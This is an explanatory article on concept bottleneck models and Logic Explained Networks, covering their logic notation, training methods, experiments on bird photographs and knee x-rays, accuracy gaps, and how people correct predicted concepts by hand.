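# Concept Bottleneck Models and Logic Explained Networks

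## What it means for a network to use named concepts and rules

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a set of properties with human-readable names, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. A Logic Explained Network, proposed by Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues in *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), takes such properties as input and gives a logical rule for each answer. Both are forms of interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose workings a person can follow. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a radiologist who uses a model to help grade knee x-rays for arthritis. When the model predicts severe arthritis, she asks whether it would still do so if it had detected no bone spur.

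The radiologist cannot answer that question with an ordinary image classifier, which turns pixel values into a grade through numerical layers trained only to reduce error on the grade. The network may well respond to bone spurs, but no single number inside it represents "bone spur", so she has nothing to set to zero. She could paint the spur out of the x-ray, but that would also alter the outline and texture of the bone, and if the grade changed she would not know which alteration had caused it. Adding a second output that reports bone spurs does not help either. Koh and colleagues consider this design, called multi-task learning, and point out that overwriting the reported concept does not change the grade, because the grade does not depend on it.

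A concept bottleneck model makes the grade depend on it. A *concept* is a property with a human-readable name that a network predicts or receives as a score, usually between 0 and 1. The *concept encoder*, written g, maps the raw input x to a list of k concept scores. The *label predictor*, written f, maps those scores to the final answer, so the whole model computes

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The image can affect the answer only through the k numbers in the middle. The radiologist can therefore answer the earlier question by reading the scores g(x), replacing the one for "bone spur" with zero, running f again and comparing the two grades. The knee model of Koh and colleagues has ten such numbers. Each one scores a feature that radiologists themselves use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint space, on a scale rather than as yes or no.

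The procedure is reliable only to the extent that each score tracks the concept it is named after. If the number labelled "bone spur" does not track bone spurs, overwriting it does not show how the network's answer depends on them. Koh and colleagues therefore measure both *task accuracy*, how often the final answer is right, and *concept accuracy*, how often the predicted concepts are right.

The answer she gets also describes the model rather than the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. A model can use swelling as a clue, and correcting a wrong swelling score can make its arthritis grade more accurate, but causing or relieving the swelling in the patient would not affect the arthritis.

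### Heat maps and probes

A heat map, or saliency map, is a more familiar way of explaining an image classifier, and it leaves the network unchanged. It traces the network's loss back to the input image and marks the pixels that influence the loss most. A radiologist might see a bright patch at the edge of a joint, but she would still have to work out whether a spur, a narrowed gap or a flaw in the image was responsible. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) report in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that several recent works have questioned explanations that use raw features such as pixels.

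A probe comes closer to her vocabulary. It is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a finished network's internal activations to see whether they can read a concept from them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts concept bottlenecks with a relative of the probe, the concept activation vector. This vector is a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to a concept, and researchers can measure how sensitive the network's answer is to changes along it.

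Koh and colleagues tested how well linear probes recover the concepts from a standard network. On a bird recognition task, the probes got 9 percent of concepts wrong on average, compared with 3 percent for a concept bottleneck model. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and gives no credit for correct absences, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck model. On the knee X-ray task, the average error was 0.68 standard deviations for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck model. Probing a network designed to learn interpretable features without being given named concepts did no better than probing the standard one. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because only the bottleneck models had the concept labels during training, but a practitioner who has such labels does face this choice.

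Even an accurate probe would not show that the network uses a concept. A probe can show that "narrow joint space" is readable from the activations, but Koh and colleagues note that it is unclear how to edit the activations so that only this concept changes. Without such an edit, it is hard to test whether the concept affects the grade.

### The logic of a rule

A bottleneck shows which concept scores reached the label predictor, but not how the predictor combined them. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which gives each concept a weight for each species. For the knee task, they used a small three-layer network, and readers can't tell from its weights how it combines its ten inputs. Ciravegna and colleagues express the combination as a logical formula.

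Suppose there were a bird called the dune starling, whose males have black wings and a straight bill and whose females have brown wings and a hooked bill. Two concepts are enough to recognise it, "black wing" and "hooked bill". Logic needs values that are plainly true or false, so the first step is to round each score at 0.5, which treats a score of 0.51 exactly like one of 0.99. Three connectives then build larger statements:

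- NOT (written ¬) turns true into false and false into true.
- AND (∧) is true when both its parts are true.
- OR (∨) is true when at least one part is true, so it includes the case of both.

A *truth table* lists every combination of concept values with the answer for each:

| black wing | hooked bill | dune starling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (female) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (male) |
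| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To turn the table into a formula, write an AND for each row whose answer is 1 and join these with OR:

(¬black wing ∧ hooked bill) ∨ (black wing ∧ ¬hooked bill).

An OR of ANDs like this is in *disjunctive normal form*, and any truth table with at least one 1 in its last column can be written this way. The function here is the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things holds. Ciravegna and colleagues also use it as their worked example. The form read directly from the table is often longer than necessary. In their example, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) is equivalent to "nose".

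A formula does not yet say how it relates to the class. There are three possibilities, and confusing them leads to real mistakes:

- **If.** A bird is a dune starling *if* it has black wings and no hooked bill. In symbols the arrow runs from formula to class: (black wing ∧ ¬hooked bill) → dune starling. This is true, but it covers only the males.
- **Only if.** A bird is a dune starling *only if* it has black wings or a hooked bill. Here the arrow runs from class to formula: dune starling → (black wing ∨ hooked bill). This is true as well, but it lets in birds that have both.
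- **If and only if.** With the full formula from the table the arrow runs both ways (↔), and the rule describes the class completely.

Someone who read the first rule as an "only if" would exclude every female. Ciravegna and colleagues reverse the names used above. They call class → formula the "IF rule", as in "if it is a dune starling, then it has black wings or a hooked bill", and formula → class the "Only IF rule". Their experiments concentrate on two-way rules, which hold in both directions, so the naming difference doesn't matter there.

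The last piece of notation is "for all", written ∀. The rule "for all x, x is a dune starling if and only if ..." covers every possible case, including those nobody has observed, and one counterexample refutes it. Two concepts have four possible combinations of true and false, but k concepts have 2 to the power k, which for 112 concepts is about 5 × 10³³. Any collection of photographs contains only a tiny fraction of these. Ciravegna and colleagues state that they assume their rules carry over to unseen combinations. When the input is an image, their rules apply to g(x), the concepts as the encoder predicted them. If the encoder mistakes a shadow for a black wing, a rule that correctly describes the network can still be wrong about the bird.

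A rule written in named concepts is specific enough for a reader to show that it is wrong. For example, a network that follows the rule "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf" classifies a picture as a wolf exactly when it contains both snow and a tree. A reader can see from this rule that nearly all the wolf pictures used in training must have come from snowy woods.

### The bird dataset

Most experiments on these networks use one collection of photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr, about 60 for most species, and had crowdworkers filter and label them. They took the concepts from an online tool for identifying birds. There are 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has fifteen choices. All are visible, and most describe the colour, pattern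 or shape of a body part. Telling the species apart was hard at the time, and the baseline in the paper identified the right one in 10.3 percent of uncropped photographs.

The attribute labels are noisy. According to Koh and colleagues, each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might label a belly red where another would label it rufous (reddish-brown). The researchers cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow pictures have the label "black wing", every crow picture gets it. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. Much of the later work uses these 112, and some uses a similar filter that leaves 108.

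The vote removes noise, but it also gives all photographs of a species identical concept labels, whatever each picture shows. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these labels don't fit every photograph, because a part may be hidden or the sexes or ages may differ. If 60 percent of the dune starlings in the collection were male, the vote would label every female as having black wings and a straight bill. The vote also makes the logic easier than it would be in nature. Each species occupies one row of the truth table, so a single AND describes it in full, provided no other species shares the row. The predicted concepts still vary from photograph to photograph. The knee x-rays, by contrast, are labelled individually, so two knees of the same grade can have different concepts.

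Caltech (2011) warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, a large collection used to pretrain many vision networks. The bird models of Koh and colleagues start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so that network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs. This probably matters more for the absolute accuracy figures than for comparisons between models with the same starting point. Knab and colleagues list annotation biases and limited complexity among the dataset's other faults.

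### Where the two ideas come from

The practice of predicting named properties first predates CUB. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as "eyeglasses", "gray hair" and "smiling". They then trained a final classifier to decide whether two photographs show the same person by comparing only the two lists of attribute scores. On a standard benchmark, this cut the error rate by 23.92 percent relative to the best earlier method. Each attribute needed at least a thousand labelled examples, and the team spent a month and less than $5,000 collecting over 125,000 labels on which three crowdworkers agreed.

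They also saw that some of what identifies a face is hard to put into words, so they built a second set of classifiers that score how much a person's nose or mouth resembles that of one of 60 reference people. Combining these with the attributes brought the reduction to 31.68 percent, more than either set achieved alone, which suggests that the 65 named attributes missed some information useful for identifying faces.

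In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used named attributes differently, to recognize animals for which the system had no training pictures. A classifier that has learned "striped" from tigers can help identify zebras if a table lists them as striped. Their data, available from ISTA as *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, consist of 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. Networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate than both systems. Koh and colleagues write that this left the impression that named concepts reduce accuracy, and in their own paper they return to the old design with modern networks.

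The rules come from a separate line of work on extracting logic from trained networks. Ciravegna and colleagues cite CRED (2001) and its extension DeepRED (2016). DeepRED works backwards from the output, fitting a decision tree to predict each neuron from the previous layer. It then merges the trees into one formula per class, written in terms of the network's inputs. If those inputs are pixels, the formula is about pixels. A Logic Explained Network avoids this by requiring every input to have a name. When the data have no named inputs, as with photographs, a concept encoder can supply them, and the network then serves as the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model.

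Research on concept bottlenecks has grown quickly since 2020. In a May 2026 survey, Knab and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers, with 2 each from 2020 and 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. They attribute part of the growth to language models and vision-language models, which can propose concepts and detect them in images without hand-made labels. More than 80 percent of the papers work only with images. A linear layer is by far the most common label predictor, and the survey's table lists only six works with a symbolic predictor, the category that includes logical rules.

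## The concept bottleneck and three ways to train it

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer as f(g(x)), so two different x-rays get the same grade if the concept encoder g gives them the same ten concept scores. The prediction is therefore conditionally independent of the image given the predicted concepts.

The bottleneck determines which numbers the answer depends on, but it doesn't limit what information those numbers contain. The difference between 0.83 and 0.91 for "black wing" may reflect something about the bird other than its wings. This extra information is called concept leakage, and a later section covers it. Ordinary training requires only that each concept be predictable from its own unit in the network. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the reverse requirement, that the unit's value be predictable from the concept.

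One way to restrict it is to pass less information to the label predictor f. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguishes *soft* models, which give f the scores as continuous numbers, from *hard* models, which give it only zeros and ones. On CUB's bird photographs, Park found almost the same species accuracy for the soft model (67.5 percent) and the hard one (67.3 percent). Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, found a larger difference on the same data when they trained both parts of the model together, with 70.8 percent for the soft model and 65.0 percent for the hard one.

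### Converting an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues start with a network that goes from pixels to answer and resize a layer near the end to k units, one per concept. They then add a term to the training loss that penalises each unit for departing from its concept's label. The network up to that layer is g, and the rest is f. This method requires concept labels only during training, since the finished model predicts the concepts itself.

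The knee x-ray model starts with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet. This feeds a layer of ten concept units, and a small network with 50 units in each of its first two layers then computes the grade from them. The bird model uses a larger pretrained network, Inception-v3, and 112 concept units. The single linear layer after them has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, plus a constant for each of the 200 species.

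To test whether narrowing a network to ten or 112 units reduces its accuracy, Koh and colleagues trained a "standard" model that has the narrow layer but no concept loss, and another without the narrow layer. Their errors were almost the same, at 0.441 and 0.443 on the knees and 17.5 and 17.3 percent on the birds. Any accuracy a concept bottleneck loses on these tasks therefore comes from requiring the units to match named concepts.

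The recipe can fail in a way that accuracy does not reveal. Many recent models leave a pretrained network frozen, compute the concept scores from its features z with one linear layer, and compute the answer from the scores with another. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear layers in a row amount to one:

f(g(x)) = W_f W_c z = W z.

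If there are at least as many concepts as features, W can be any linear classifier, whatever the units in between are named. Tapli and colleagues gave such a model random letter strings in place of concepts, and it still classified more than 85 percent of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they added a non-linear step inside the concept encoder, meaningless concepts lowered the model's accuracy by roughly 25 points. The early models mostly avoid this problem because training on the concept labels changes the many non-linear layers below the bottleneck.

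### Three losses

Every training example has an input xᵢ, concept labels cᵢ₁ to cᵢₖ and a correct answer yᵢ. L_Y is the loss on the answer, and L_C is the loss on a single concept. Both are squared errors for the knee data and cross-entropies for the bird data. Cross-entropy grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting f and g.

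**Independent training** fits the two parts separately, both on the true concept labels:

- g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)
- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

**Sequential training** fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on the scores that g produces:

- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

**Joint training** fits both at once, with a weight λ > 0 on the concept loss:

- f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

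Suppose the encoder measures the joint gap well but often misses small bone spurs. Under independent training, f learns only from the radiologists' labels, where "bone spur" is reliable, so it gives the concept a large weight. In use, f applies that same weight to the encoder's unreliable estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this train-test mismatch as the trade-off for keeping the concepts closest to their human meaning. Sequential training keeps the same encoder but removes the mismatch by training f on the encoder's estimates, so f can learn to rely more on the joint gap. Joint training lets the encoder change too, so the "bone spur" unit can shift towards any image feature that helps predict the grade, as long as the gain on the grade outweighs the loss on the concept.

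The independent regime has a compensating advantage when a person replaces predicted concepts with true ones, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values.

The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the answer loss. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is the standard model, whose k units have no assigned meaning. As λ grows without limit, the concept loss outweighs any improvement on the answer. The concept labels alone then determine g, and f adapts to its output, which is sequential training. Independent training does not match any value of λ, because its label predictor is never trained on predicted concepts.

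In practice, λ is tuned. Koh and colleagues chose the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on held-out data, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The bird loss sums 112 concept terms, so at 0.01 their combined weight is 1.12, compared with 1 for the task term. On the knees, with only ten concepts, a λ of 0.01 was too small. The units matched their named concepts so poorly that replacing their outputs with the true concept values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

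Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found the same effect in a bird model that scores each concept from a small image patch. Adding joint training lowered the model's concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent, but a linear classifier could then identify 55 percent of species from the scores, up from 43 percent.

### The founding experiment

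The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with or at high risk of knee arthritis. They cover 4,172 patients, and each of the 36,369 data points is one knee at one of five visits. Koh and colleagues split the data by patient, so nobody appears in both the training and the test set. They dropped eight of the 18 recorded concepts, each absent in at least 95 percent of the training x-rays, because including them had made the grades less accurate. The remaining ten describe bone spurs at four sites, hardened bone at four sites and narrowing of the joint space on two sides.

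The way the concepts were labelled may favour the bottleneck. For most concepts, the radiologists had examined only people with a grade of at least 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, in one knee at some visit. The researchers followed earlier work in entering zero for everyone else, then merged grades 0 and 1 because the concepts no longer distinguished them. By construction, the people who were not examined therefore have mostly zeros as concept labels and the lowest grade.

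The table gives errors on test data. The knee errors are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true values. Knee grades run from 0 to 3 after the merger, and errors on the knee concepts are in standard deviations. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
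| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee dataset. Sequential and joint training gave about 5 percent less error than the standard model, a difference well outside the variation between training runs. The independent model's error varied too much between runs to distinguish it from the standard model's. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra labels rather than the architecture, because the multi-task network, which also predicts concepts but has no bottleneck, improved as well.

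On the birds, the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. Joint training also gave the lowest concept error, despite the pull described above, probably because the concept labels were set by majority vote within each species. This makes a bird's labels a function of its species, so anything that helps the model recognise the species also helps it predict the labels.

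The probe figures in the last two columns come from the previous section. For the knee data, the researchers tried probes on many layers and kept the best. Even so, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models.

Saralajew and colleagues later compared the voted concept labels for the birds with what annotators had marked in each photograph, and found that the two agree on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. A concept encoder that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82 percent, so the 97 percent in the table must come partly from recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the annotators' own concept labels, without any image. The best identified species with 37.5 percent accuracy, about half that of the bottleneck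 models. Since a single crowdworker labelled each photograph, this isn't a strict limit on what the concepts can predict, but it makes the bird result weak evidence that the named concepts alone are enough to identify the species. The knee result is stronger evidence because its concept labels describe individual x-rays.

#### Fewer x-rays

Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on random subsets of the data. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model matched the standard model trained on all of it. It needed fewer x-rays but more labels, because each image has eleven (ten concepts and a grade). A quarter of the 21,340 training images therefore requires nearly 59,000 labels, compared with 21,340 grades for the standard model. This is worthwhile when each new image requires another invasive or expensive procedure and a doctor has to look at the image anyway. The bird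 data showed no similar reduction in the number of images needed. The standard and joint models were more accurate than the independent and sequential models at every size, with the joint model slightly ahead when data were scarce.

#### New backgrounds

A network trained on bird photographs can learn to use the background as well as the bird to identify the species. To test this, the researchers cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background; all robins might appear against the sky, for example. For the test, they changed which type of background went with each species. The standard model misidentified the species in 62.7 percent of test images, the sequential model in 49.6 percent, and the other two bottleneck models in 48.2 percent.

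The explanation is that species share concepts. If a forest path appears only behind the black-billed cuckoo, a model can identify the species from the path alone. But "black wing" belongs to at least ten species, because of how the researchers had filtered the concepts, so it appears against at least ten kinds of background. The background therefore predicts the concept much less reliably than it predicts the species. It still has some effect, since concept errors rose to about 7 percent, twice their usual level, and the models still misidentified nearly half the birds. Koh and colleagues don't expect the same benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts. Predicting a concept first offers no protection if the concept correlates with the background as closely as the answer does.

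### When a bottleneck should help

Koh and colleagues analyzed a simplified linear case to understand why the bottleneck model can beat the standard model. The input has d independent, normally distributed components. The k concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The standard model is one regression from input to answer. The independent bottleneck model uses one regression from input to concepts and another from concepts to answer.

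No model can predict the noise, so the useful quantity is the *excess error*, the mean squared error above that of the best possible predictor. In a regression with n examples, it is roughly the noise variance times the number of weights, divided by n. The standard model estimates d weights in the presence of both kinds of noise, which gives (σ_Y² + σ_C²)·d/n. In the bottleneck model, the second regression estimates only k weights under the answer's noise, at a cost of at most σ_Y²·k/n. The first works with all d inputs but only the concepts' noise, and adds σ_C²·d/n. Dividing one total by the other gives their bound for large n:

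excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With k = 10 concepts, d = 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. With 10,000 examples, the excess error is about 0.012 for the bottleneck model and 0.122 for the standard model. Both models also have an unavoidable error of 1.1, so the bottleneck reduces total error by only about 9 percent. Its advantage shrinks as the concepts get noisier. The bound rises to 0.505 at σ_C² = 1 and to 0.91 at σ_C² = 10.

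A bottleneck can increase error, as the bird results show, even though the bound never exceeds 1 when there are no more concepts than inputs. The bound's assumptions explain the discrepancy. The most important is that the input affects the answer only through the listed concepts. If a relevant concept is missing, the bottleneck model keeps an error that no amount of data removes, while the standard model's excess error keeps shrinking, so the ratio grows without limit. The derivation also assumes that the concepts are uncorrelated, that the number of examples is very large, and that each of the bottleneck model's two regressions has its own set of n examples, while the standard model has only one such set.

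The knee task fits the first assumption unusually well, since radiologists define the grade by these features, and there are only ten concepts, compared with 262,144 pixels in an x-ray. It is less clear whether the concepts are also less noisy than the grade. Two radiologists assessed every grade and a third settled some of their disagreements, but only one radiologist assessed most of the concepts.

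Hayashi and Sawada (2023) later analysed three-layer linear networks in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*. They found that a concept bottleneck drastically changes the error on new data compared with an ordinary network, but adding the concepts as extra outputs does not.

### The accuracy gap in 2026

Accuracies from different papers are a poor guide to how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy today. Park's ordinary soft model from 2026 classifies CUB species with 67.5 percent accuracy, while the 2020 joint model of Koh and colleagues reached 80.1 percent, presumably because the underlying networks and training differ. A fair test compares a bottleneck model with an unconstrained one built on the same pretrained network.

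Galliamov and colleagues trained soft joint models on human-annotated concepts for two datasets, AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) and aPY (animals and everyday objects). Tapli and colleagues used concept lists written by a language model, a non-linear encoder, and a label predictor trained partly to imitate the unconstrained classifier. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order by first extracting recurring patterns from a trained network's internal activations. They had a language model name the patterns and label images for them, then trained a sequential bottleneck model on those labels. They also kept the explanations short, so that five concepts on average account for 95 percent of a decision.

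| Source | Task | Bottleneck | Unconstrained | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galliamov and colleagues | AwA2 | 87.6% | 89.3% | 1.7 |
| Galliamov and colleagues | aPY | 79.7% | 86.6% | 6.9 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet, 100 classes | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 |
| Tapli and colleagues | Places365 (scenes) | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |
| De Santis and colleagues | CUB | 73.7% | 76.7% | 3.0 |
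| De Santis and colleagues | ImageNet | 72.2% | 76.2% | 4.0 |

The smallest gaps come from even newer work. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from patterns found inside a pretrained network, but adds them to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing each for how well it explains what the current model still gets wrong relative to an unconstrained "teacher". Over six image tasks, the resulting model trailed the teacher by 0.4 points on average. It was 1.1 points ahead on flowers and 2.2 behind on skin lesions, where it needed 447 concepts. The teacher is a small classifier on the same frozen features, which is easier to match than a network trained end to end.

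The gap also depends on the choice of pretrained networks. Tapli and colleagues use one network to extract image features and another, a vision-language model, to score each image against the concept names. These scores serve as the training targets. On the 100 ImageNet classes, a stronger image network alone cut the gap from nearly 6 points to 3.0, and a different vision-language model alone cut it to 1.2. Making both changes cut it to 0.4 (96.1 percent against 96.6). Tapli and colleagues caution that such models still need testing for leakage, since concept scores that encode the answer would also close the gap.

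A bottleneck now lowers accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points, depending on the networks it builds on and how well its concepts cover the task. De Santis et al. and Stammer et al. keep the loss small by taking the concepts from the network and naming them afterwards, which leaves open whether the names fit. When the concepts are listed in advance, their meanings are clear, but accuracy depends on whether the list includes what the task requires.

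## Correcting predicted concepts by hand

The accuracies so far are those of a model working alone. A concept bottleneck also lets a person step in halfway. She looks at the predicted concepts, replaces any she believes are wrong, and has the label predictor compute the answer again. This is an *intervention*. If S is the set of concepts she replaces and R the rest, the new answer is

ŷ = f(c_S, ĉ_R),

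where c_S holds her values and ĉ_R the encoder's scores. The radiologist who set "bone spur" to zero was posing a hypothetical question. Here the person enters what she takes to be the true value, in order to get a better answer.

An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept without changing the patient, so it can help even when the concept is a sign of the condition being predicted rather than its cause, as swelling is for arthritis. Suppose half the knees in a clinic have severe arthritis, and 80 percent of those are swollen, compared with 20 percent of the others. A model that uses only this concept should predict an 80 percent chance of severe arthritis for a swollen knee and a 20 percent chance otherwise. If the encoder misses the swelling in a knee, the model predicts 20 percent, and a doctor who corrects the concept score raises the prediction to 80 percent.

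### Overwriting a score

On the knee x-rays, predicted and true concepts share a scale, so a person can replace the predicted value with the true one. Correction is harder in the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, because the label predictor takes *logits* instead of probabilities. A logit is an unbounded number ℓ that the sigmoid function turns into a probability, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.95. A concept that is certainly present has probability 1, which would need an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore take the logits that the concept receives over the training data, and enter their 95th percentile if the concept is present and their 5th if it is absent.

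This device can reduce accuracy even when the person and the model agree, as Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose the 95th percentile for "black wing" is 3, and the encoder gives 4 to a bird whose wing is black. A person who confirms the prediction lowers the logit to 3, which weakens the evidence for a black wing. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose label predictor takes probabilities. Its error without corrections was higher, at 22.4 percent instead of 19.9, but it improved more with corrections.

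For the birds, one query corrects all the wing-colour concepts together, because someone who looks at a wing can name its colour. Koh and colleagues also replace a concept only if the photograph shows the relevant part. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) tested the common alternative of entering zero for hidden parts. The test used only photographs for which the model had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. A black tern whose wing is hidden still has black wings, and a zero counts as evidence that it does not.

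### What corrections gained on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues used an "oracle" that looked up the true concept values in the dataset, so no person took part in their experiments. For the knee data, the oracle supplied concepts in a fixed order chosen beforehand on held-out data. Supplying two concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, whereas the choice of training method had changed it by less than 0.02. Because most of the concept labels come from a single radiologist, Koh and colleagues think this hints that one radiologist working with the model could outperform either alone, but they say careful studies with people would be needed to show it.

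The independent model, whose label predictor had learned from true concept values, was slightly less accurate than the others with no corrections, but the most accurate once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, the model was about as accurate but gained less from corrections. The reason remains unexplained. A mismatch between training and use cannot be the whole reason, because the independent version showed the same effect. Since two models with equal task and concept accuracy can respond differently to corrections, anyone who plans to rely on corrections needs to measure their effect separately.

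Corrections also substantially improved the bird models, though the gain was large only after several groups of concepts had been corrected, partly because the oracle supplied them in random order. Another reason the bird results are optimistic is that the "true" values are majority-voted, so they describe the species and not always the bird in the picture. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the dataset while a few have white. For the white ones, corrections reduce the error only if they change the concept to "black". A person who correctly described the bird in the picture could push the model away from the right species.

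In experiments by Shin and colleagues, correcting all concepts reduced the error on bird images to zero, because the voted concept labels almost determine the species. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin images with concepts labelled by dermatologists, the error was still about 29 percent after the same correction. Corrections raised the average error of the sequential and joint models on this dataset.

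### Choosing which concept to ask about

Few experts will check 112 concepts per photograph, so the order of the questions matters. A simple rule is to ask the expert about the concept whose score is closest to 0.5. Shin and colleagues found that this rule halved the error on the bird photographs after 12 corrected concepts, while random choice needed 43. After 20 corrections, the rule had reduced the error by more than 16 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for random choice. Correcting the worst predictions first works even better, but requires knowing the true values in advance.

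An uncertain concept may have no bearing on the answer. Another of their rules therefore scores each concept j by how much the answer would be expected to change:

s_j = (1 − ĉ_j) · D(ŷ with c_j = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_j · D(ŷ with c_j = 1 ‖ ŷ).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If there are two possible answers and the probability of one changes from q to p, then D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

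Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a bird is a dune starling, and the choice is between two questions:

| Concept | Score | Chance of dune starling if absent | If present | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey legs | 0.5 | 58% | 62% | 0.0008 |
| hooked bill | 0.8 | 20% | 70% | 0.084 |

For the bill, the divergence is 0.335 if the concept turns out absent and 0.022 if present, so s = 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.022 ≈ 0.084. The first rule would select the legs, because 0.5 is the most uncertain score possible. The second selects the bill, whose s is a hundred times higher. The second rule runs the label predictor about twice per concept, or 226 times for 112 concepts, but this takes little time compared with an expert's work. On the skin images it did best of the rules that don't need the true values, although its lead over random choice was smaller than the leads on the birds.

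Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine both considerations and subtract a price:

score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost.

They tune the three weights on held-out data. For chest x-rays, they set the cost at 1 for concepts a layperson can recognise, such as a fracture, and at 3 or 10 for harder ones. Their influence term is the difference between the expected probability of the current answer after the question and its probability now. As written, the formula lets possible rises and falls cancel out. In the example above, the expected probability is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 60 percent, the same as the current probability, so the bill would have no influence.

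The combined rule still beat either part alone on the bird data. The gain from five questions was 5 to 10 percent over competitive methods, according to the paper's abstract, and 20 to 25 percent over any fixed order, according to its results.

For one bird, the rule selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. A fixed order selected the bill and wing colour, which the encoder could already detect. The rule's choices are better if a table of species supplies the correct values, as in this experiment, but a birdwatcher with only the photograph might not be able to supply them.

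Shen and colleagues choose small sets of concepts for a person to check, instead of single concepts. They first round the concepts to 0 or 1 and train a sum of shallow decision trees to imitate the label predictor. Each bird follows one path through each tree, and each path tests at most three concepts. The method ranks the paths by how unevenly their contributions are spread over the possible species, and a person checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path first. The trees are less accurate than the linear predictor they imitate (75.9 percent compared with 79.8 on CUB), but become more accurate than it after a person has checked three sets. Part of that advantage may come from how corrections are entered, since the trees received zeros and ones while the linear model received percentiles.

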